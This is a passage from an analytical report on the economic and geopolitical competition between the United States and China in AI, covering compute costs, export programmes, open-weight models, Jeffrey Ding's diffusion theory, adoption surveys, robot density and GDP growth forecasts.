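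Most of the profit from AI has gone to suppliers of computing power. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue, and made an operating loss. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, close to half of it with Microsoft, and earned $13 billion. Its adjusted losses widened again in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). For now, investors are covering part of the cost of serving users, including hundreds of millions of free users abroad, but this autumn's fall in AI share prices suggests that they will not do so indefinitely.

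When a German company pays for Claude, much of the money stays in the United States because it goes from Anthropic to American cloud and chip companies, though some of it then reaches TSMC and other foreign suppliers. Chinese developers keep less of the value of their open-weight models. The American company behind Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the American company Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3 from servers in the United States. Moonshot may earn little when others host its models. If China is to gain much from this kind of popularity, much of the gain will have to be political.

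### Selling AI as foreign policy

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) argued for such a policy the same month, on the grounds that it would bring American companies export revenue and market share in large, fast-growing countries.

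Financing may decide whether the programme reaches poorer countries. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* points out that many of them lack the power supply, money and technical staff to use AI, so better models alone will not win them over. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) proposes that the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender with about $43 billion in loans and other commitments, pay for data centres and cloud services abroad.

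In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, whose members sign a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and on avoiding dependence on suppliers that could coerce them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration is not a treaty, so members can still buy from China.

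China was offering its own packages well before the American programme began. Huawei has combined 5G networks with cloud services in Egypt and cybersecurity training in Indonesia, and Chinese suppliers can now add DeepSeek's models, according to The Cipher Brief. Buyers often decide that the low price and convenience outweigh the risk of being spied on or cut off. JPMorganChase expects China to seek data, influence over standards and geopolitical leverage by becoming the provider of other countries' infrastructure.

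An open-weight model gives its developer less leverage than the rest of the package. Once a ministry has downloaded Qwen, Beijing cannot take it back, though Alibaba could stop releasing new versions. An American company can switch off access to a closed model within hours. The features that attract foreign governments to open models therefore also make the models less useful for coercion. Open models may still build goodwill and draw customers towards Chinese cloud services. Because of that possibility, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that American companies license their models more permissively.

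An AI model's popularity in a country is also poor evidence of political influence there. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, according to Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek*. All three governments were close to Beijing long before DeepSeek existed, and American companies have limited access to their markets. Political alignment probably explains DeepSeek's market share in these countries, rather than the reverse. Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where DeepSeek has 18 and 17 percent, would be better places to look for a change in policy.

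### When supply or refusal changed a government's conduct

The clearest American success is in the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, had close ties to Chinese suppliers. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 with both governments' support, and the Emirates later won American approval for a very large data centre that is now under construction. The causal link is unusually well documented, because G42 began the change before the investment and the approval, and Xiao said it was making the change because it had to choose.

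Malaysia is a less certain case. In July 2025, soon after reports that Washington was considering limits on chip sales to the country, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. The timing suggests that American pressure worked, though Malaysia also wanted to protect its own data-centre industry. It did not get lasting relief in return, because the American rule of November 2026 still requires licences for most chip sales to Malaysia.

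In both countries American leverage came from chips. No government is known to have changed course to keep access to a chatbot or a frontier model. When OpenAI blocked users in China in July 2024, ChatGPT's global growth barely changed, and Beijing, which already blocked ChatGPT, had no reason to offer a concession. Chinese developers faced less foreign competition at home. Similarly, ChatGPT is unavailable in Russia, where DeepSeek has become a leading service, as ORF's *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation* notes.

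A refusal can also frighten customers who were not its target. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself, but the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. The case involves ordinary software and an international body, but European governments that buy American AI also worry about losing access.

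China's best example of using leverage as a supplier is its restriction of rare-earth exports in 2025, which helped it win a delay to one American export control, even though it had entered that industry after others. A supplier's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace when it makes a threat, and moving first is only one way to become hard to replace.

### Buyers who use both suppliers

Many governments have responded by refusing to choose between the two countries. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration soon after its national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of Sea-Lion V4, a model for South-East Asian languages. South Korea is also a member, yet its developers now build on Chinese models more often than on American ones. India accounted for about 20 percent of DeepSeek's monthly users in early 2025, more than any country except China, and later joined Pax Silica.

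The Emirates have gone furthest in combining American chips with Chinese models. In 2025 researchers in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on China's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. G42's break with Chinese hardware did not extend to Chinese software. Washington gained influence over where the country buys its chips, but much less over which models its researchers use.

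This kind of hedging is easy because governments can choose models and chips separately. A government can run Chinese weights on American hardware, keep its data at home and change the model later. It is less protected if the base model's developer stops releasing new versions, so some countries also pay for models of their own. These are expensive and have few users so far. Only 14.9 percent of new models from South Korean developers used a South Korean base, even though the country has several large technology companies.

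Chips are much harder to hedge, because a government that wants a large supply of alternatives to American designs has to turn mainly to Huawei, which cannot yet meet demand in China.

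## China's emphasis on adoption across the economy

If innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, a country gains most from AI by using it, whoever invented it. China's "AI Plus" programme follows this reasoning. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese theory in which leadership comes from "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than from one breakthrough model. The paper leaves open whether China prefers this approach or took it up because of a shortage of chips.

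A country that adopts AI early can produce more from the same workers and machines. This is a first-mover advantage only if part of the gain lasts after its rivals adopt the same tools. CSIS suggests it could last if early productivity gains help China pay for better models and infrastructure, which would raise productivity further.

### Ding's theory and the one it opposes

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the best-known academic version of the claim. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues against the "leading-sector" theory, in which a country becomes powerful by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. Under that theory, the country's companies earn monopoly profits while foreigners lack the technology, and those profits pay for further growth and military strength. The advantage comes early and shrinks as others learn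 to copy the technology.

Ding thinks general-purpose technologies such as electricity matter more than any single industry. Their benefits take decades to appear because companies have to redesign their factories and retrain their staff. The country that spreads such a technology through the most industries pulls ahead, even if foreigners invented it.

Ding argues that some countries spread a technology faster than others because of their "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training schemes, professional bodies and technical standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. Anyone can buy a machine, but engineers have to adapt the technology to each business, because a bakery and a shipyard need different things from it. A country with many competent engineers can therefore overtake one with more brilliant inventors.

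Ding limits the claim to long-run economic growth. In testimony to the same US commission, Ding (2023) accepted that innovation may be the better measure for other sources of influence, such as prestige. So even if the theory is right, a lead in frontier models could still be valuable for purposes other than growth.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three periods in which one country overtook another or seemed about to.

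In the leading-sector account, Britain rose between 1780 and 1840 because it dominated cotton and steam. Ding credits the spread of iron machinery through many industries. Steam engines spread slowly, and water still drove many British factories in the 1830s. France had excellent scientific schools, but they trained a small elite, often for state service. Britain had many more millwrights, machine makers and apprentices, and from the 1820s mechanics' institutes offered evening classes to working men. The Americans who bought spinning machines before Samuel Slater arrived lacked this kind of skill and couldn't make the machines work well.

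**The United States, 1870–1914.** The United States overtook Britain, although the leading-sector theory would make Germany a strong candidate to do so, since it led the world in synthetic dyes and had many of the best chemists. Ding credits interchangeable manufacture, which means machining parts so precisely that any one fits any product of the same design. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges, many of them founded with federal land grants after 1862, trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and engineering societies promoted common standards for parts such as screws. Electricity came too late to explain the change, because most of its productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s.

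**Japan and the United States, 1960–2000.** By the late 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy, but it never did. Ding argues that the United States used computers in more industries than Japan did, including finance and retail. American universities had set up separate computer science departments earlier than Japanese universities, which gave American companies a large supply of programmers.

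The German and Japanese cases are good evidence against a simple leading-sector theory, because each country dominated an important new industry and neither became the world's leading economy. They are weaker evidence for Ding's alternative, because other factors could also explain the outcomes. The United States had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, while Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990 and then a shrinking workforce. Ding also chose the decisive technology for each period knowing which country had won. Electricity is the obvious choice for the late nineteenth century, and a historian who chose it might have reached a different conclusion. Golder and Tellis had a similar problem deciding which product category a pioneer belonged to.

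If Ding is right, inventing a technology first brings little lasting economic advantage. For example, the United States took the idea of interchangeable gun parts partly from France. A lead in adoption might last longer, because a country can buy machines in a year but may need a generation to build a training system. But that lead would come from better training, so a country that trained its engineers well might do nearly as well after a later start.

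### Why adoption surveys contradict one another

Under Ding's theory, it matters whether China or the United States uses AI more widely. Of the three comparisons CSIS collected, one puts China ahead, one shows a tie, and one puts the United States ahead. The newsletter China Innovation Watch compares an official Chinese count with an American survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) gives the highest figure for China.

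| Survey | Who and what it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations "using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Official Chinese count, December 2025 | Whole population, generative AI in the past six months | 42.8% | – |
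| St. Louis Fed, November 2025 | Working-age adults using generative AI | – | 54.6% |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Online adults, AI tools in the past year | 89% | – |

SAS surveyed 1,600 decision-makers worldwide, so its national samples were small. "Using" AI can also mean anything from having one team try a chatbot to rebuilding a company's operations. China led by 18 percentage points on use, but the United States was slightly ahead on full implementation. China may therefore have more companies experimenting with AI but slightly fewer that have fully implemented it.

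Greater China and North America nearly tie in McKinsey's survey, but respondents in the two regions use AI differently. In Greater China, 25 percent used it only for work and 31 percent for both work and private purposes, compared with 15 and 42 percent in North America. Each pair adds up to the region's total, so the survey seems to have counted individuals who use AI for work. In one place, CSIS treats the totals as shares of organisations, which would be a different result. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot counts in a survey of individuals, even if the employer has never bought an AI product.

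The official Chinese count of 602 million users is four times the 150 million implied by Microsoft's estimate a month earlier. Microsoft collects data from its own products and adjusts the results for each country, a method that could easily miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The official figure includes anyone who used generative AI even once in six months, so regular use may be much lower. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, and notes that open models are hard to track because companies can download and adapt them.

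The two surveys of AI use in China and the United States don't show which country has the higher rate, because they cover different age groups. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind, with 42.8 percent against 54.6 percent, but the Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners, while the American one covers only adults of working age. China has about 977 million people of working age. If all 602 million Chinese users belonged to that group, China's rate would be 62 percent, higher than the American one. If more than about 11 percent of those users were outside that age group, the United States would still be ahead.

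S&P Global's 89 percent figure for China is a poor guide to adoption across the economy because it comes from people who were already online, which leaves out those least likely to use AI. It also covers the use of "AI tools" in general over a full year. Indian respondents reported almost the same rate, 86 percent, even though many Indians are not online at all. The survey can still show how quickly AI is spreading among Chinese internet users, whose rate of use has nearly doubled since 2024.

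### Robots and AI in factories

China's lead is much clearer in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted 295,000 robots installed in China in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the Chinese share at 59 percent for 2025. China's position looks different when measured by robots per worker, as Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade report on IFR's latest figures, shows.

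| | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | IFR |
| Robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | CSIS |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 | Evertiq |
| World rank by robots per worker, 2025 | 19th | 8th | Evertiq |

China has five times as many robots as the United States but more than nine times as many factory workers. It ranked much higher in robot density before IFR revised its figures. IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* put the 2023 figure at 470 robots per 10,000 workers. IFR later switched to updated Chinese labour statistics and reported 166 for 2024, up 17 percent from the year before. That implies a revised 2023 figure of about 142, less than a third of the original. The old calculation probably left out tens of millions of workers, perhaps many of them in small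 private factories. Articles that still rank China third in the world are using the old number.

China is catching up quickly even on the revised figures. Its robot density rose 16 percent in 2025, while American density rose 5 percent. If both rates continued, China would overtake the United States in about five years. Jeff Burnstein, president of an American automation association, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly at its present pace. The IFR expects Chinese installations to keep growing by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029.

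Three industries installed 72 percent of the new robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electronics companies installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700. Under Ding's theory, robots in food processing, furniture and other industries where they are still rare would matter more. The 44 percent rise in metal and machinery installations is a sign that automation is spreading beyond electronics and cars.

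China gained its position in robotics even though Japan and Germany had large robot industries long before it did. The president of the International Federation of Robotics credits a national strategy that China launched about ten years ago. Chinese manufacturers now supply 55 percent of the robots installed in China.

Robot counts are also an imperfect measure of AI use. They include welding arms that repeat a fixed program without AI, and they miss AI outside robots, such as in standalone cameras that find faulty parts. Machines that rely heavily on AI are still rare. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with the 354,000 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are only experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines. American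 companies still lead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match China's scale of production.

### Progress towards the 2027 target

Progress towards the "AI Plus" target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 depends on what counts as adoption. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan considers the goals ambitious but describes the plan's suggestions on data, computing capacity and talent as "pretty vague".

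If the target meant the share of people who use generative AI, China would be well on its way to meeting it. That share rose by 25 points in 2025 to 42.8 percent, and another 27 points in two years would be enough. Microsoft's figure is only 15.4 percent of working-age people, which would make the same target look out of reach. Neither figure measures how many companies run AI agents, which is closer to what the plan describes. Beijing could probably declare success in 2027 by choosing a measure that produces a high figure.

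### China's factories, engineers and state support

The case for China starts with its manufacturing base. Chan points out that robots share parts with electric cars, smartphones, batteries and sensors, all of which China makes in large quantities. A company that needs a new motor or sensor may find several suppliers nearby and can test the result in a working factory. Each installation can reveal faults that the supplier fixes in the next version. If Chinese companies learn this way for several years before others start, their experience could give them a first-mover advantage.

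Ding doubts that China has the skills he considers decisive, even though it trains far more engineers each year than the United States does. A mechanical engineer may know a production line well but not know how to connect it to an AI system. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding lists a shortage of skilled people among the obstacles to AI adoption, along with regulation and slow adoption of related technologies.

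The Chinese state pays for part of the effort. Embodied AI is a priority for its new $138 billion venture capital fund, and local governments have set up centres where human operators generate training data for robots. CSIS notes that China often subsidises whole industries instead of single companies, which leads to fierce competition. It can speed up adoption by lowering prices, but it also reduces profits. Total profits in China's electric-car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, and companies with thin margins have less money for new equipment. Support can also end suddenly, as 34 percent of industries receive it for only one year.

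### Cloud services, software and ordinary companies

Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Ding (2024) criticises assessments of national power that concentrate on innovation in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. He compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024). Patents, scientific papers and research spending mostly reflect what leading companies and universities do, and are a poor guide to conditions at a supplier with 80 employees that still plans production on paper.

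According to Ding, Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt digital factories, smart sensors and important industrial software. Global Finance's *Stakes Rising In The US-China AI Race* reports his view that China also trails the United States in industrial uses of cloud computing. AI depends on these technologies. To predict when a machine will fail, for example, a factory needs sensors, software that records their readings and enough computing capacity to analyse them. A company that already keeps its data in the cloud can often add AI by subscribing to another service, but one without digital records has to create them first.

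ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* makes a similar argument about infrastructure and notes that Alibaba has promised to spend $53 billion on AI and cloud computing, more than it spent on them in the previous decade. The investment will add capacity, but small manufacturers still need a reason to use it and someone who knows how to do so.

Much of Ding's evidence predates the recent surge in Chinese AI. He testified in February 2023, and his article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute appeared four months before DeepSeek released R1. In Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked him whether China's technology companies and its enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. Open-weight models remove one obstacle, since a small company can use a good model without paying its developer. But American companies can use them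 too, as Airbnb does with Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service.

IFR's revision supports Ding's account of how widely Chinese factories had adopted robots, but the growth since then suggests that this part of the deficit is shrinking. The available evidence still favours the United States in industrial software and cloud services. China is ahead in total users and new robots, but nobody has shown that it is ahead in adoption across the economy.

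### From companies using AI to output gained

The number of companies using AI is a poor measure of what they gain from it. Suppose China and the United States each have 100 factories of equal size. In China 80 of them use AI and each produces 1 percent more as a result, so total output rises by 0.8 percent. In the United States only 40 use it, but each produces 5 percent more, and total output rises by 2 percent. China would rank far ahead in a survey of adoption, even though the United States gained more than twice as much.

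The American bank Citi estimates that AI gives China's whole economy an efficiency gain of about 1.8 percent. It surveyed users and inferred from their trust in AI's answers that they save about 30 minutes a day, which it equates to 4.3 percent of waking hours. It then adjusted that figure for the share of people who use AI.

That estimate is probably too high. It treats half an hour as 4.3 percent of the day, which implies a day of less than 12 hours. With a 16-hour waking day, the final figure would fall to about 1.3 percent. Trust is also a weak substitute for measured time, since people can trust a wrong answer and then spend an hour correcting it. Even real savings add to output only if people use the time to produce more. Citi's figure covers the whole day, so some of the saving may come from planning holidays or doing homework.

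Researchers could get better evidence by following the same Chinese companies for several years before and after they adopted AI. They would record what each company used AI for, how much it produced per hour of work, and what it spent on software, equipment and training. Revenue alone could be misleading, because a carmaker that builds more cars might earn less if competition pushes prices down. Researchers would therefore need to count products or adjust revenue for price changes, and check for changes in quality.

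Researchers would also need a fair comparison, because strong companies tend to adopt AI first. If one province paid small factories to install AI two years before a similar province did, they could compare the two groups during the gap. Results for small suppliers would test Ding's claim about weak diffusion beyond the leading companies.

The same data could show whether early adoption brings a lasting gain. If factories in the later province reached the same output per hour within a year or two of adopting AI, the early factories would have had only a temporary lead. If the early factories were still ahead five years later, and had kept customers or skills the others could not gain, moving first would be a plausible cause. To apply the result to the contest between countries, researchers would need comparable records from American companies.

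## Growth forecasts and when the gains would show

Many claims that a country will gain from an early start in AI rest on forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, collects nine such forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) and asks whether AI could divide the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Part of the paper promotes the president's policies, but its table is a useful starting point because it shows how widely the forecasts differ.

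### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest, a change historians call the "Great Divergence". The Council sees a similar pattern forming in AI. It ranks the United States first on most measures of investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third.

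Those rankings show which countries are ahead, and the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence for moving first than it may seem. The great divide was between countries that industrialised and those that did not, which fell far behind. The United States got working cotton mills about 19 years after Britain and still overtook it before the First World War, so starting second did it little harm in the long run.

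AI is also spreading faster than cotton machinery did. According to a Microsoft report cited by the Council, seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trails the United States by only 11 months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. If AI causes a second divergence, it seems more likely to leave the poorest countries behind both the United States and China than to leave one of those two behind the other.

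### What drives the estimates

The forecasts come from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT; Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF); Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks; the consultancies Oxford Economics, McKinsey and PwC; the bank Goldman Sachs; and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Each figure is how much higher GDP would be with AI than without it. The last column spreads the gain evenly over the period.

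| Forecast | Gain in GDP | Period | Region | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | US | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% | 10 years | US | 0.15 points |
| Oxford Economics, 2024 | 1.8–4% | 8 years | US | 0.2–0.5 points |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | World | – |
| Alonso and colleagues, 2022 | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | US | – |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% | 10 years | World | 0.7 points |
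| PwC, 2025 | 1–15% | 10 years | World | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | 20–45% | 10 years | US | 1.8–3.8 points |

The ninth forecast, by the economist Robin Hanson, is in different units. In 2001 Hanson found that the economy would grow by at least 45 percent a year if machines could do every human task. After ten years at that rate it would be 41 times as large, while the highest estimate from Aldasoro and colleagues would make it 1.45 times as large. The other eight forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour.

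Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take on and how much it will save on each. For his low estimate, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by their value, and that companies would find it worth using for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early chatbot experiments suggested that AI would cut the cost of each of these tasks by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent, and the investment that follows raises the gain in GDP to 0.9 percent or more.

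The result is very sensitive to these inputs. If companies used AI for all the exposed tasks, the productivity gain would be 2.9 percent, and if the savings also doubled, it would be 5.8 percent, not far below Goldman Sachs's figure for GDP. The experiments tested tools from around 2023, and today's models can complete much longer tasks, so Acemoglu's inputs now look low, but the remaining tasks may be harder to automate. An article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, contrasts Acemoglu's doubts about complex tasks that depend on context with the optimism of Aghion and Bunel, who also expect AI to speed up the discovery of new ideas. Aldasoro and colleagues get their high figures by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat.

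None of the forecasts in the table gives a separate figure for China, so the Council cannot use them to show that the United States would pull ahead of its main rival. Alonso and colleagues come closest to addressing whether countries would diverge. In their model, the American gain is largest if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, because poorer countries then lose the advantage of cheap labour. Losing that advantage might hurt China less than it once would have, since Chinese factories already install more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

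### Spending on AI and productivity from AI

AI-related investment in the first half of 2025 does not rule out the lowest few growth forecasts, although the Council concludes that it seems to. The Council reports that this investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent. The main problem is that this figure measures what companies spent on equipment, whereas Acemoglu was forecasting what AI would help people produce. The figure also covers only six months, so the actual addition to GDP was about 0.65 percent, less than even Acemoglu's minimum.

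Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Suppose a country with a GDP of 100 spends 1 on data centres this year and 2 next year. The increase adds one percentage point to next year's growth. If spending then stays at 2, it adds nothing more to growth, and if it falls back to 1, it subtracts a point. Productivity gains can outlast the construction, because a company that has learned to do the same work in fewer hours can keep doing so after it stops building. Some of the spending also goes abroad. When an American company buys processors made in Taiwan, statisticians count them as investment but subtract them as imports.

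The Council compares the boom to railway building, which rose from 0.2 percent of American GDP in 1830 to 0.9 percent in 1839 and peaked at 2.6 percent in 1854. But these figures are levels of spending, while the 1.3 percent is a contribution to growth, and the Council says in a footnote that it could not find the equivalent figure for railways. Railway building probably added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth from 1830 to 1839, so AI spending has risen much faster. American companies' capital spending on AI was about 1.6 percent of GDP in 2025, still below the railway peak.

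Economists look for the lasting effect in total factor productivity, the change in output that isn't explained by changes in the amount of labour and capital. The Council accepts that this measure responds late, and suggests watching investment, model performance, prices and adoption in the meantime. Those are reasonable early signs that AI is spreading, but none of them shows that a country is producing more with it.

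### Forecasts for particular countries

PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017) made the best-known forecast by country. It put China's gain at 26.1 percent of GDP by 2030, or $7 trillion, and North America's at 14.5 percent, or $3.7 trillion. Together they would receive almost 70 percent of the world's gain. Northern Europe would gain 9.9 percent of GDP and Latin America 5.4 percent.

PwC's reasons for expecting China to gain more have little to do with moving first, so its forecast is not a prediction that China would win the race. As *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains, PwC's economists estimated how AI had affected productivity in the past, scored about 300 possible uses of AI by how much they would improve products, and fed the results into a model of world trade. China's projected gains were larger mostly because it had more room to improve. Its workers produced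 less, so good technology would make a bigger difference, and it had so little AI that any given investment would be a large proportional increase. Its markets were also less competitive, so new companies would push prices down further.

PwC expected North America to gain first. It forecast that the American productivity effect would grow quickly and peak around 2025, and that China's would then overtake it. In this forecast, the follower ends up with the larger gain, which is close to the opposite of a first-mover advantage.

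PwC's forecasts depend on several rough judgements. PwC asked its own economists to estimate how much AI would improve products, and used a general index of innovation to decide how much slower each region would adopt AI. When it assumed that adoption would take ten years longer, the world's gain in 2030 fell from 14 percent to 9.8 percent. It also assumed that new companies could enter markets as easily as before, but warned that this might not hold if existing firms kept their data to themselves. A year after the first forecast, PwC was using a more conservative assumption of 20 percent for China, according to The Innovator. By 2025, its range for the world's gain was 1 to 15 percent.

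In September 2018, McKinsey's research institute forecast that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth until 2030. It expected gains of 20 to 25 percent for the leading countries and 5 to 15 percent for developing ones. Unlike PwC, McKinsey modelled early and late adopters among companies. "Front-runners", which would fully absorb AI within five to seven years, might double their cash flow by 2030, while "laggards" might lose about 20 percent of theirs.

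McKinsey's model partly assumes the large first-mover advantage it appears to show. Its laggards were companies that had not fully adopted AI by 2030, so the comparison is little guide to how a company would do if it fully adopted AI three years late. Front-runners also started with better technology, and some of their gain would come from taking customers from laggards in the same country. A country could not get that part of the gain by turning all its companies into front-runners, because they would be taking customers from one another.

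More recent work has focused on gaps between rich and poor countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modeled AI's effect on growth using how much of a country's work AI can affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. They found that the effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, and they expect the gap to persist even if poorer countries improve their preparation and access.

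*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 16 industries in 56 economies. It finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain most from AI, and that the effects are larger in countries with better digital infrastructure, clearer rules and more skilled workers.

Both papers describe a "rich get richer" pattern, while PwC predicted that a less productive country would gain most. The disagreement matters for China, which has strong AI companies and infrastructure but much lower income per person than the United States. The IMF classes China as an emerging market, along with dozens of countries that have no frontier AI developer, so the group's average results are a poor guide to China. Neither paper measures timing, and a well-prepared country might gain more than a badly prepared one even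 if both adopted AI at the same time.

### Why electricity and computers took so long

The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in the country's factories. By 1920 they supplied about half, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

Part of the delay came from replacing equipment that still worked, but most of it came from the way factories used the new motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts. Owners at first just swapped the engine for a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The main benefit came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop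 one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and people who knew how to design them.

Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Council attributes much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, though economists have also suggested that the statistics missed some of the benefits or that computers were less useful than people thought. One estimate the Council cites is that information technology had raised American GDP by about 14 percent by 2009. If AI added 7 percent in ten years, that would be half the gain in far less time.

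Measured productivity can even fall at first. If ten of a company's 100 employees spend a year preparing its records for AI, the company pays 100 people but sells only what 90 can produce, so its measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The statistics mostly leave out the value of the new system, which appears later as an unexplained jump in output. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the "productivity J-curve".

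AI should spread faster than electricity did, because companies can use it on computers they already own. The Council reports that 45 percent of American companies were paying for AI by January 2026, up from 7 percent three years earlier. But only about 10 percent were using it to produce goods and services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent in 2023. The gap between those figures is probably a rough measure of how much reorganising companies still have to do.

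### How long a gain would take to show

Even after AI starts to raise output, the effect has to stand out from the ordinary changes in growth caused by things like interest rates, wars and harvests. Suppose a country's annual growth typically differs from its long-run average by about one percentage point. Averaging over several years cancels out some of that variation. The typical error in the average, called the standard error, is one point divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is half a point after four years and a fifth of a point after 25.

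By a common rule of thumb, an effect is clear when it exceeds two standard errors. Chance alone would produce so large a difference only about one time in 20. The number of years needed is then

(2 × yearly variation ÷ extra growth per year)².

| Gain in GDP over ten years | Extra growth per year | Time needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.15 points | About 180 years |
| 7% | 0.7 points | About nine years |
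| 45% | 3.8 points | Less than one year |

The smallest gain, 1.5 percent of GDP, would never be visible in national growth figures because it would stop growing after ten years, but it would still be worth more than $450 billion a year to the United States. A gain of 45 percent would be obvious almost at once. Nobody has seen one, which is evidence that AI has not yet begun to add that much each year, though it might later.

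The calculation is simpler than reality in ways that mostly make the gains look easier to see:

- It assumes that economists know exactly how fast the economy would have grown without AI. If they have to estimate this from the previous 20 years, the 7 percent gain takes about 15 years to detect instead of nine.
- Growth can vary by more than a point, especially in decades with a deep recession. If it varies by two points, every time in the table is four times as long.
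- The gain arrives evenly. With the slow start that PwC expected, the early years would show even less, though the steep middle part of the curve would be easier to spot.
- Each year's growth is independent of the last. In practice a slump can last for several years, which makes a long run of data less informative than it looks.

Even a clear change in growth would not prove that AI caused it, because a new tax policy or cheaper energy could have the same effect.

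### Growth in 2026

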